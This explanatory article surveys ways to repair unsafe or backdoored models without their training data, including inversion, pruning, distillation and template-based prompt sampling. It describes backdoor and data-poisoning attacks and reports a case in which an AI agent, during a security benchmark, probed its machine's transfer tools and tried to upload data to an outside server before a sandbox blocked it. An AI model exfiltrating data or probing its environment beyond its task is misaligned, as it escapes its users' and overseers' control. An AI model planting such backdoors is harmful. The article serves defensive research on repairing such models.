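# Fixing unsafe behavior in models whose training data is unavailable or restricted

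## What a repairer lacks when the training data is missing

A machine-learning model is a program whose behavior depends on numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. The trained model doesn't need those examples to run, so developers can share the weights without the data, and most do. Models whose weights anyone can download, usually without the data, are called open-weight models.

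The standard ways of correcting a model use its training data, but the repairer, meaning whoever holds the weights and tries to correct the model's behavior, often has none of it. Research on data-free repair looks for ways to correct a model without any of the original training data, though these methods often use other data or other models.

Suppose a company wants an assistant for doctors. It downloads Mistral 7B Instruct, an open-weight language model, and fine-tunes it on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that uses fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. A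 LoRA of rank 8 trains two thin matrices with a total of 65,536 numbers and adds their product to the original matrix.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, fine-tuned Mistral on MedQA and then gave it harmful requests from four public safety test sets. A second model, built to recognize unsafe text, marked 41% of Mistral's answers as unsafe (its harmful-response rate). The rate was between 41% and 51% for all five fine-tuning tasks they tried, including school mathematics, so the medical questions in particular were not the cause. The rate also rose for Meta's Llama 3, from 10.5% to 22.9% on one of the test sets, while it trained on mathematics problems.

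*FORGE* (2026), which presents a repair method for language models, lists the usual options after such a discovery: retrain from scratch, fine-tune broadly and risk damaging behavior that was fine, or leave the defect unfixed. The company cannot retrain from scratch without the training data. A common precaution when fine-tuning is to mix in the model's alignment data, the examples from which it first learned how to behave and when to refuse, but the company does not have those either. Of the four models that Fang and colleagues tested, only OLMo 2 came with its training corpus.

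### Why the data is missing

Training data is most often missing because the developer never published it. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents behind 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses general text. Of the 27 open-weight entries, 23 gave the size of the data, five met the criterion on how the developer acquired it, and one met the criterion on disclosing public datasets. None gave enough information for an outsider to reproduce the data. All 14 entries in the audit's fully open group gave enough, so a repairer who can choose the model can avoid much of the problem. Newer releases do not reliably disclose more. The report on the first Llama listed its data sources and the share of each, but the later Llama reports have no equivalent list.

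Some of the most popular models come from developers who disclose little. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year before March 2026, according to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which covers much more than data, gave the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek 26 and 32 points out of 100. Alignment data is undisclosed even for most open-weight models.

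A developer can also destroy data. OpenAI used two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, to train GPT-3. It stopped training on them in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022, according to a letter from its lawyers quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). The deleted data came from the pirate library LibGen, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). After a deletion like this, the developer can trace a fault to the deleted texts no better than an outsider can.

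Permission to use data may cover only training. As ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) interprets a copyright case against Anthropic, Judge Alsup expected the company to delete the books after training, because keeping a permanent library from pirate sources could count as a separate, infringing use. A license for a single use would similarly leave a later repairer without the data.

Privacy can also make training data unavailable. A hospital might be free to share a diagnostic model but not the patient scans it was trained on. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues, 2025) gives privacy and storage costs as two general reasons why model owners no longer hold their training data.

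### What training data does in an ordinary repair

A repairer uses training data to help locate the fault, to supply the right answers, and to preserve the model's other behavior. Backdoor removal in image classifiers illustrates all three uses.

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker might paste a small yellow square onto some of the training pictures and label every one of them "speed limit". The finished classifier reads ordinary traffic signs correctly and calls a stop sign with a yellow square a speed limit. If 1,000 test pictures carry the square and the classifier assigns 930 of them to the attacker's class, the attack success rate (ASR) is 93%. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, describe many removal methods with a single formula:

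$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The set $B$ contains clean pictures $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, and $L$ measures its error. The inner step (max) searches for one pattern $\delta$ that causes as much error as possible when added to every picture. This pattern is the repairer's guess at the trigger. The outer step (min) then changes the weights until the classifier labels the pictures correctly even with the pattern added.

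**Locating the fault.** The search for $\delta$ works well on real pictures because the classifier is robust on them, so only a strong pattern makes it misclassify a whole batch. Chen and colleagues compared real traffic-sign pictures with ones they had reconstructed from the classifier using an existing technique. The search returned a pattern of size 41.4 on the real pictures and 32.2 on the reconstructions. Because a weaker pattern was enough to make the classifier misclassify the reconstructions, the search is liable to find that pattern and miss the attacker's trigger. Even with reconstructions that looked almost perfect, the average ASR after the repair was more than ten times as high as with real pictures.

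A language model's fault may be hard to reproduce. By October 2026, users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next more than three million times (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). That month, the Canadian AI company Cohere ran a security benchmark that asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox blocked the upload. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. The behavior appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000, which could still mean up to 100 calls a week for a service that handles ten million calls a week.

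Cohere could not tell whether the upload was deliberate or a leftover from training. According to *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026), other researchers suspected a leftover, because developers train agents in thousands of practice environments, and if Alibaba's regularly saved files to the company's own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. Someone with access to those environments could search them for the storage address. Cohere had only the weights, so it gave the model the start of the model's own network command and sampled hundreds of completions. Between 23% and 36% of them targeted an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Critics objected that this method steers the model toward the behavior. They are right about the percentages, which measure what the model does once such a command has begun,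 not how often it begins one.

The labels $y_i$ in the formula supply the right answers. For a language model, the right answer is a written response, such as the refusal that the developer wanted after a harmful request. A repairer without pairs of inputs and answers has to get the answers elsewhere, for example from another model. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher gives a picture a 70% chance of being a stop sign, 25% of being a yield sign and 5% of being something else, the student learns to produce those probabilities, and nobody has to label the picture. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, including a backdoor if the student's training inputs trigger it.

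Removing one fault from a model can damage unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on real training data helps prevent this because the model already fits that data. Chen and colleagues measured the gradient, which shows how strongly and in which direction an example pushes each weight. For 90% of clean pictures, the total gradient was 0.001 or less, so fine-tuning on them barely changes the model's ordinary behavior. The reconstructed pictures produced larger gradients, and accuracy on normal inputs dropped quickly when Chen and colleagues used them for the repair.

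A language model has no single accuracy to watch, and researchers often measure the drift with KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a model answers a harmless question with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and a repair makes the split even. The KL divergence between the original and repaired distributions is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the repair had not changed these probabilities. The result depends on which prompts the repairer tries, and without the training data the repairer has to guess which ones matter.

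The dependence on data is clearest in unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. If a customer asks a company to forget her photographs, the ideal outcome is the model that the company would have obtained by training again without them. For simple models one can approximate that outcome in a single step, which Ahmed and colleagues take from earlier work:

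$$w_{\text{new}} = w^* + H_r^{-1}\,\nabla_f$$

Here $w^*$ is the current weights and $\nabla_f$ is the gradient on the photographs to forget. The full version adds random noise to mask small leaks. $H_r$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the error on all the *remaining* data curves upward as the weights move in each direction. Its inverse allows large changes to the weights in directions where the remaining data hardly constrains them and keeps changes small elsewhere. Without the remaining data, nobody can compute $H_r$ directly. Ahmed and colleagues add that it also becomes hard to verify that the information is gone and that performance on the rest is preserved.

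### What the repairer may still have

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on any input, compute gradients and read its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes an input. A customer who can reach a model only through a developer's online service can usually just send inputs and read outputs. Some methods need little more than the weights. For example, Ahmed and colleagues estimate the missing $H_r$ from the weights and the data to be forgotten, but their guarantees hold for linear classifiers, which are far simpler than a language model.

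An earlier or related checkpoint, a version of the model saved before the fault appeared, is very useful as a reference model, which a repair method can compare with or copy from. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes such a repair for models that refuse less after fine-tuning. It uses an activation direction, the difference between a model's average activations on two kinds of input. If a layer had two activations, averaging (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones, the direction would be (2, 0). The method copies this "refusal direction" from the safe base model into some of the fine-tuned model's weight matrices, with no further training. The company with the medical assistant could try this because it still has the Mistral model it started from, though the repair can only bring back refusals that the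 original had. Cohere suspected the download itself, and in that case the method has no safe model to copy from.

Public data of a similar kind can stand in for the original, directly or through a generator. Chen and colleagues reconstruct pictures with an image generator, which must have been trained on clean data, or the reconstructions could contain the trigger. They call their method "in-distribution-data-free" because the repairer needs none of the data used to train the classifier being repaired, though the method still requires pictures from another source. A safety classifier is the equivalent resource for text. Fang and colleagues have the model write its own safety examples, use a safety classifier to find the unsafe answers, usually under 10% of the total, and then revise them.

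Sometimes the repairer has only examples of failure. *FORGE* starts from one known failing case, finds the token (a word or piece of a word) at which the bad behavior first emerges, and makes a small change to the weights. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) assumes the defender has a set of harmful requests but no outside safe answers or clean reference model. The defense records how the released model refuses those requests and uses the record to check whether later fine-tuning weakens the refusals. If the model rarely refuses, the defender asks it to write a brief refusal and records that.

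Two methods that count as data-free can therefore suit quite different repairers. The medical company has a predecessor model, any number of failing prompts and a choice of public safety classifiers. Cohere had one failing prompt, which did not trigger the failure the second time.

### Prompts from the chat template

One more resource comes with the weights of nearly every chat model. Such a model reads a conversation as one continuous text, in which special markers show where the user's turn begins, where it ends and where the assistant's answer starts. This fixed frame is the chat template. *Magpie* (2024) splits it into the part before the user's request and the part after it, so that the full input is

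$$x = T_{\text{pre-query}} \oplus q \oplus T_{\text{post-query}}$$

where $q$ is the request and $\oplus$ means joining the pieces end to end. Normally a person supplies $q$. If the repairer enters only the opening part and lets the model continue, the model does what it always does and predicts what comes next, and what comes next after that marker is a user's request. It will write a plausible one, perhaps a question about which material to use for building a nest. The repairer then puts this request into the complete template and collects the model's answer. Repeating the process thousands of times yields a dataset of requests and answers without a single original example.

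Requests sampled this way can be about anything, but a safety repair needs requests about dangerous subjects. *Magpie* can steer the topic through the system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, but several prominent models don't support one. Fang and colleagues wrote a prompt to elicit safety-related requests without a system prompt.

Fang and colleagues use KL divergence to split the difference between such a dataset and the real alignment data into two terms. The first measures how far the invented requests are from the original ones, and the second measures how far the model's answers are from those its developer taught it. They argue that the second term is negligible for a capable model that has learned its alignment data well. That is reasonable if the model's safety training is still intact. But once the model has begun to give unsafe answers, sampling will reproduce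 those too, and the repairer needs another source for the right ones.

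## Reconstructing training inputs from a model in order to repair it

If a classifier's training images are unavailable, developers can try to create substitutes from the classifier itself using model inversion. This method keeps the classifier's weights fixed and adjusts an image to make the classifier respond as it would to a typical training image. Privacy researchers have studied inversion mainly as an attack, because the resulting images can reveal what was in the training data.

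Suppose the repairer wants a picture for the class "stop sign". The search starts from random pixels, to which the classifier gives a low probability of being a stop sign. The repairer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, which shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the probability. Each pixel then moves a little in the helpful direction, and the process repeats, often thousands of times. As a formula,

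$$x_{\text{syn}} \in \arg\min_{x}\ L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the classifier with its weights $\theta$, $y$ is the class the repairer wants, and $L$ is the same loss that training uses.

On color photographs, the result usually looks like noise. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so the search can adjust 3,072 numbers. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to one of the ten classes. A huge number of pixel combinations bring the loss close to zero, but hardly any of them look like photographs, and the loss does not favor those that do.

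Noise of this kind is almost useless for training. In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) used it to train a student model from a teacher that classified 95.4% of real CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The student reached 13.6% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. They then penalized extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, as the earlier DeepDream technique does, and the student reached 30%.

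### Getting realistic pictures

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale the activations during training to keep them in a steady range. Each of these layers stores a running mean and variance for every channel, a channel being the output of one of the layer's filters. These numbers come with the weights, so anyone who downloads such a classifier also downloads a rough statistical summary of its training data. The method of Yin and colleagues, DeepInversion, penalizes a batch of reconstructed pictures $\hat{x}$ for departing from that summary:

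$$R_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x})=\sum_l \big\|\mu_l(\hat{x})-\mu_l^{\text{BN}}\big\|_2+\sum_l \big\|\sigma_l^2(\hat{x})-\sigma_l^{2,\text{BN}}\big\|_2$$

Here $\mu_l(\hat{x})$ and $\sigma_l^2(\hat{x})$ are the mean and variance that the reconstructions produce in layer $l$, and the terms marked BN are the stored values. If a layer had one channel with a stored mean of 0.8 and the reconstructions averaged 0.3, the layer would add 0.5 to the first sum. The search minimizes this penalty together with the classification loss and the DeepDream penalties. The student reached 91.4% with DeepInversion's pictures. A variant that also favors pictures on which student and teacher disagree raised this to 93.3%, about two points below the teacher.

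The method relies on statistics stored in batch-normalization layers, which vision transformers, a newer kind of image model, don't have. *InvCoSS* (2025) gets around this by running the whole training set through the trained model once and saving the statistics. A developer who expects to delete the data could do that in advance, but someone who downloads an ordinary vision transformer can't. *Sparse Model Inversion* (2025) aims to make inverting vision transformers efficient for data-free uses. The stored averages of a backdoored classifier are computed partly from the poisoned pictures, which is another reason for caution if a repairer suspects a backdoor.

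A pretrained image generator restricts the search to realistic pictures from the start. The usual choice is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, called the latent vector, into a picture, and the discriminator $D$ scores how real a picture looks. Training pits them against each other until the generator's pictures score well. For inversion, the repairer adjusts $z$ and leaves the pixels to the generator:

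$$z^* \in \arg\min_{z}\ L\big(f_\theta(G(z)),\,y\big)-D\big(G(z)\big)$$

Generative model inversion (GMI) subtracts the discriminator's score to favor realistic pictures. Its reconstructions of traffic signs are recognizable as signs of the right class.

### FRED, and why realistic pictures were not enough

Chen and colleagues wanted to use reconstructed images in the min-max backdoor removal described earlier, which they carried out with an existing algorithm, I-BAU. The images GMI produced interfered with both of I-BAU's steps, the search for the trigger and the fine-tuning.

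A better generator helped only in part. With StyleGAN, a stronger generator, the signs looked almost perfect, but the pattern that the search found on them was still closer in size to the one from GMI's pictures than to the one from real pictures. Chen and colleagues concluded that the pictures also had to be stable, meaning that small changes to the input or to the weights should barely affect the classifier's output on them. Their method, FRED, adds a loss for each kind of stability. The data-perturbation loss covers changes to the input:

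$$L_{\text{dp}}(z,\delta)=-\,\text{CosSim}\big(f_\theta(G(z)),\ f_\theta(G(z)+\delta)\big)$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of scores point in the same direction, so this loss is lowest when adding the pattern $\delta$ makes no difference. FRED alternates between adjusting $\delta$ to maximize its effect on the current batch of pictures and adjusting the pictures to reduce that effect. Using these pictures instead of GMI's increased the size of the pattern found during removal, closing about three quarters of the gap to the size found with real pictures.

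The model-perturbation loss covers changes to the weights:

$$L_{\text{mp}}(z)=\big\|\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(G(z)),\,y\big)\big\|_1$$

One loss measures the total size of the gradient that a picture produces on the model's weights. Minimizing it selects reconstructions that, like real training pictures, produce almost no gradient. The best coefficient for this loss relative to the others varies from task to task. Chen and colleagues try several values and keep the one that gives the smallest sum of losses. A repairer needs no test pictures for this.

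They also measured each loss's contribution on a traffic-sign classifier with a small square as the trigger. Repairing the model with GMI's pictures gave an accuracy of 86.5% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 10.1%. Adding $L_{\text{mp}}$ alone raised accuracy to 92.7%, and $L_{\text{dp}}$ alone raised it to 89.3%. Either one lowered the ASR to between 8% and 9%. Adding both raised accuracy to 94.5% and lowered the ASR to 5.9%.

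The main comparison used a classifier of German traffic signs and 20 pictures per class for the repair, except in the column for public pictures, where the repair used the generator's entire training set of Chinese traffic signs. Each cell gives accuracy on clean signs, then the ASR, both as fractions averaged over three runs.

| Attack and what its trigger does | Before repair | Real pictures | Public pictures | Plain inversion | GMI | FRED |
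|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet: warps the picture slightly | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.34 | 0.17 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.16 | 0.94 / 0.05 |
| Blend: mixes in a second image | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.08 | 0.47 / 0.51 | 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.82 / 0.48 | 0.92 / 0.22 |
| L2 invisible: adds a barely visible pattern | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.06 | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.95 / 0.06 | 0.94 / 0.48 | 0.94 / 0.01 |
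| Trojan watermark: stamps a watermark | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.01 | 0.47 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.09 | 0.84 / 0.30 | 0.87 / 0.09 |

Against WaNet, FRED worked exactly as well as using real pictures, while plain inversion ruined the classifier and failed to remove the backdoor. Against Blend, the backdoor still worked on more than one in five signs with the trigger after repair with FRED. The watermark repair lowered accuracy by 11 points.

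Some of the backdoor that remains after a repair is due to the removal algorithm. On a face classifier with the Blend attack, repair with FRED's reconstructions left an attack success rate (ASR) of 52%, and repair with real pictures of the same faces left 44%. When Chen and colleagues replaced I-BAU with an older algorithm, Neural Cleanse, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a smooth, hard-to-see trigger, the ASR was 43% with real pictures and 46% with FRED's. Even real pictures left a high ASR in both cases, so better reconstructions could not have helped much.

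FRED works much better with one real picture per class, which it can use in an additional loss that pulls each reconstruction toward the real picture in the classifier's second-to-last layer. Repairing a CIFAR-10 classifier with one real picture per class and no reconstructions left it with an accuracy of 0.52 and an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.18. Adding 20 reconstructions per class raised the accuracy to 0.85 and lowered the ASR to 0.01, slightly better than using 20 real pictures per class (0.82 and 0.03). On a traffic-sign classifier, the ASR fell from 1 to 0. The version that uses real pictures is probably more useful, since a company that has deleted its dataset may still be able to photograph a few traffic signs.

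FRED still needs public pictures of a similar kind to train the generator, such as celebrity portraits for the faces. These pictures do not explain the results by themselves, as their column in the table shows, but the choice of collection matters. For one backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier, the ASR after repair was 0.01 with a generator trained on CIFAR-10 itself, 0.02 with one trained on Tiny ImageNet, and 0.24 with one trained on Caltech-256. With about 30,000 pictures, Caltech-256 was the smallest collection and may have been too small to train a good generator. A similar public collection might not exist for confidential medical scans or factory images. *DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for an outside collection by training a generator during distillation.

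### Pruning without any pictures

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, need no inputs at all, real or reconstructed. Their method, CLP, looks for suspicious channels in the weights and sets them to zero. It relies on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how strongly a function can react to a change in its input. A function $g$ has the constant $K$ if $K$ is the smallest number for which

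$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for all inputs $x$ and $x'$. A channel that detects a small trigger has to react strongly to a small change in the picture, so its constant should be large. Computing the exact constant is hard, but the weights give an upper bound. For channel $k$ in layer $l$ it is

$$\big\|F_k^{(l)}\big\|_{\text{Lip}}\ \le\ \big\|w_k^{(l)}\big\|_{\text{Lip}}\ \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

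where $F_k^{(l)}$ is the function from the input picture to the channel, $w_k^{(l)}$ is the channel's own weights, and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix of layer $i$ can stretch a vector. All channels in a layer share the product over earlier layers, so the repairer only has to compare the channels' own stretching factors $\sigma(W_k^{(l)})$. CLP prunes a channel if

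$$\sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big) > \mu^{(l)}+u\,s^{(l)}$$

where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of these factors within the layer. If the mean is 2.0, the standard deviation 0.3 and $u$ is 3, every channel above 2.9 goes.

Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues reduced the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8%, while accuracy fell by less than one point. The success rate fell to 0.6% for WaNet and 1.9% for Blend. Their method took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

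Chen and colleagues got very different results when they ran CLP on traffic signs. It matched FRED on the barely visible triggers, but the ASR on Blend stayed at 0.85, and after the WaNet repair the classifier had an accuracy of 0.01 and an ASR of 0.99. They attribute the failures to the size of the triggers. If a channel's output must rise by 20 to activate the backdoor, and the trigger changes the picture by 1 unit, the channel needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 20 and stands out. With a trigger that changes the picture by 10 units, a constant of 2 is enough, and plenty of harmless channels may have that.

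That explains why the backdoor survived but not why accuracy was 1%, which means that CLP removed channels the classifier needed. Zheng and colleagues had seen something similar when they set the threshold $u$ close to zero, which removed nearly all channels and raised the ASR of some attacks to 100%. They also found that the best $u$ depends on the network, at about 9 for VGG-16 and 3 to 4 for most others. A badly chosen threshold may therefore partly explain the WaNet result. A repairer without clean pictures can't measure accuracy at different thresholds and would have to guess.

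### Whether reconstructed pictures can contain the trigger

If inversion for the class "speed limit" returned signs with the attacker's yellow square from the earlier example, the repairer would fine-tune on them with the label the attacker wanted, which would strengthen the backdoor. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not happen when a clean GAN generates the images.

Chen and colleagues tested whether backdoor triggers appear in reconstructed pictures by reconstructing 100 per class from traffic-sign classifiers with several kinds of backdoor, including WaNet. A separate classifier, trained to detect the triggers and perfect on held-out examples, found none in the reconstructions. Because the search might have missed them, they continued it with the explicit goal of matching triggered versions of the pictures, and the detector still found none. They also poisoned the GAN's own training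 data with one kind of trigger. The detector found no triggers when 1% or 2% of that data was poisoned, and only 2% of the reconstructions contained the trigger when half of it was.

The paper also includes a theorem about the end point of GAN training, an equilibrium in which neither the generator nor the discriminator can do better by changing alone. If the generator sometimes produced triggered pictures, the discriminator could give them a low score without misjudging any real picture. The generator would then do better by no longer producing them, so this would not be an equilibrium. The proof assumes that a small change in the latent vector changes the picture by a limited amount (a Lipschitz constant $K$), that latent vectors longer than some $B$ produce only meaningless pictures, and that nearly all triggered pictures lie at least a distance of 1 from every clean one.

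Real training only approaches an equilibrium, and the theorem covers this case as well. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that either network could still gain by changing. If the clean part of the generator's output matches the real data, the theorem excludes triggered pictures only for

$$\varepsilon<\frac{1-q'}{2}\left(\frac{1}{K\sqrt{2}}\right)^{p}\frac{e^{-B^2/2}}{\Gamma(p/2+1)}$$

where $p$ is the length of the latent vector, $q'$ is the largest share of triggered pictures that may lie close to clean ones, and $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. With $p=100$, $K=1$, $B=10$ and $q'=0$, the right side is about $3\times10^{-102}$. No practical training run comes that close to an equilibrium, so the theorem says next to nothing about the generators people use. The detection experiment is much better evidence, though only for the triggers it included.

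The assumption that triggered pictures lie far from clean ones can also fail. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor from patterns that already occur in ordinary photographs. The attacker searches the training set for a pattern that many pictures share, such as a similar 4-by-4-pixel patch in the bottom right corner, and changes only the labels of those pictures. To use the backdoor, the attacker copies the pattern into another picture. When Lee and colleagues distilled the backdoored classifiers on clean pictures, the backdoor worked in the students 95% to 99% of the time, while four conventional backdoors worked less than 1% of the time. They did not test FRED, but a generator trained on clean photographs would presumably reproduce common patterns, and inversion for the attacker's class could well select pictures that contain one.

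*Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) deliberately recovers a trigger using a different kind of search. It starts from one clean image and follows the gradients of a smoothed version of the backdoored classifier toward the attacker's class. The result closely resembles the real trigger, so the classifier's weights contain enough information to reconstruct one, and the negative result of Chen and colleagues depends on the generator.

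The generator's origin matters because a repairer who downloads a tampered one could remove one backdoor and install another. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes a tampered diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. Its pictures match the user's prompts, but those of the attacker's chosen class carry a hidden trigger, and a classifier trained on them acquires the backdoor. Chen and colleagues tested a GAN trained on partly poisoned data, which is a weaker threat than a generator an attacker designed for this purpose.

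### Repairs since 2025

The FRED experiments date from 2022 and use small classifiers. More recent repair methods tend to change an existing image slightly, or to reconstruct what the classifier computes from an image rather than the image itself.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, start from substitute images, which may be generated or taken from another public dataset. As in plain inversion, they adjust each image to lower the faulty classifier's loss on the correct label, but they change no pixel value by more than 0.1. This limit keeps each image close to a realistic one and makes it harder for the search to create a trigger.

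Wei and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor activated by a small patch. Fine-tuning on similar photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, removed the backdoor but left an accuracy of 76.4%. Adjusting the photographs first, to make them more familiar to the model, raised accuracy to 85.1%, compared with 88.7% for real pictures held back from the original dataset. The attack success rate (ASR) was below 2% in all three cases. For a harder dataset, Tiny ImageNet, they used generated pictures, and the adjustment raised accuracy from 15.4% to 39.6%. The adjustment can also preserve slightly more of the backdoor, because pictures unlike the training data push the weights further from their backdoored state. With another fine-tuning method, it raised accuracy from 79.7% to 87.0% but also raised the ASR from 0.8% to 1.3%.

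*Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) applies a related idea to unlearning. It starts with the images the model should forget, which the repairer has, and changes them slightly to create stand-ins for the remaining classes. In the paper's plots for two standard datasets, the stand-ins overlapped closely with the real images, especially for classes similar to the forgotten one.

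Other methods work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a classifier's last layer receives from the layers before it. An embedding might have a few hundred numbers where the picture has thousands, and it doesn't have to resemble a recognizable image. *DISCERN* (2026) fits a probability distribution to each class's embeddings in the original model and later draws synthetic embeddings from it to preserve the remaining classes during unlearning. Unlearning then requires no data from those classes, but the distributions must have been fitted beforehand. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) constructs synthetic embeddings from only the model and the name of the forgotten class, to check whether the class can be recovered. Because synthetic embeddings enter the network near its end, fine-tuning on them cannot correct or protect the earlier layers, where a trigger detector may be.

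If the faulty model is an image generator, the repairer can skip inversion and use images the model generates. *Elijah* (2023) repaired backdoored diffusion models with their own images, which removed the backdoor as effectively as the same number of real images. This works because a backdoored generator still produces normal images when the trigger is absent. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) also repaired diffusion models without real data, but one of its pruning variants altered the backdoor without removing it, and the attacker's image then appeared even without the trigger.

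### Why text is harder

Inversion requires gradual changes to the input, such as moving a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, which are impossible with text because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "car". A language model first replaces each token with a row from a table of embeddings, and *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains that this lookup has no useful gradient with respect to the token. One can adjust the embeddings directly, but the results generally don't correspond to actual words. *ContextBench* (2025) reports that methods using such continuous stand-ins for tokens have had partial success on smaller language models.

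The usual alternative is to swap tokens one at a time. Looking up row $i$ of the embedding table $W_E$ gives the same result as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector $e_i$, which is 1 at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Unlike the lookup, the product $e_iW_E$ has a gradient, which estimates how much each possible replacement would help. The estimate is unreliable because a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change. So the search runs the model on some of the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats. Trying every prompt is infeasible because a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens allows around $10^{54}$ prompts of ten tokens.

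*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) used such a search on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature. Searches from different starting prompts often ended with very different results, because many got stuck at prompts that no available swap could improve. ADAPT therefore grows several groups of prompts from likely next tokens and keeps the groups separate while it improves them. It outperformed three earlier methods, and one search took about 80 seconds on a single GPU.

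A prompt that activates a feature may still be gibberish, much like the noisy images that plain inversion produces. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) addresses this by also rewarding text to which the model assigns high probability. This makes the prompt more readable but does not make it a typical training example, and a repair would need thousands of those.

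Morris and colleagues gave up on generating text and searched public documents instead. Their method, SELECT, requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which developers have published for models such as Llama 3. It picks documents that would together move the old weights toward the new ones if used for training. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on news articles in four categories and then used SELECT to choose 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. A model trained on these passages classified 80% of news articles correctly, compared with 65% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. The gap between selected passages and real data was wider with 14 categories of encyclopedia entries, at 60% against 88%.

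Someone repairing a model could use such documents in place of some of the missing data when checking or preserving the model's ordinary behavior. The documents are less useful for correcting a fault, because SELECT takes the category labels from the fine-tuned model, including any wrong ones.

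## Distillation and unlearning on generated inputs

Distillation can work with inputs that look nothing like the training data. The teacher supplies the answers, so the repairer only needs inputs that draw informative answers from it. A second network can learn to generate those inputs.

In data-free distillation, the teacher $T$ stays fixed. A generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture, like the generator of a GAN, but it has no real pictures to imitate. Training rewards the generator for pictures on which the teacher and the student $S$ disagree, and it rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher on those same pictures. Yan and colleagues measure the disagreement as

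$$D(T,S;G)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\,\|T(G(z))-S(G(z))\|_1\,\big]$$

where the outputs are logits, the scores a classifier computes before it turns them into probabilities. If the teacher gives a picture the logits (4, 1, 0) and the student gives (2, 2, 0), the disagreement is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. In each round, the student takes three training steps that lower $D$, and then the generator takes one step that raises it. Once the student matches the teacher on one kind of picture, the generator can raise $D$ only by moving on to another kind. Over thousands of rounds, the student comes to match the teacher on more and more possible inputs.

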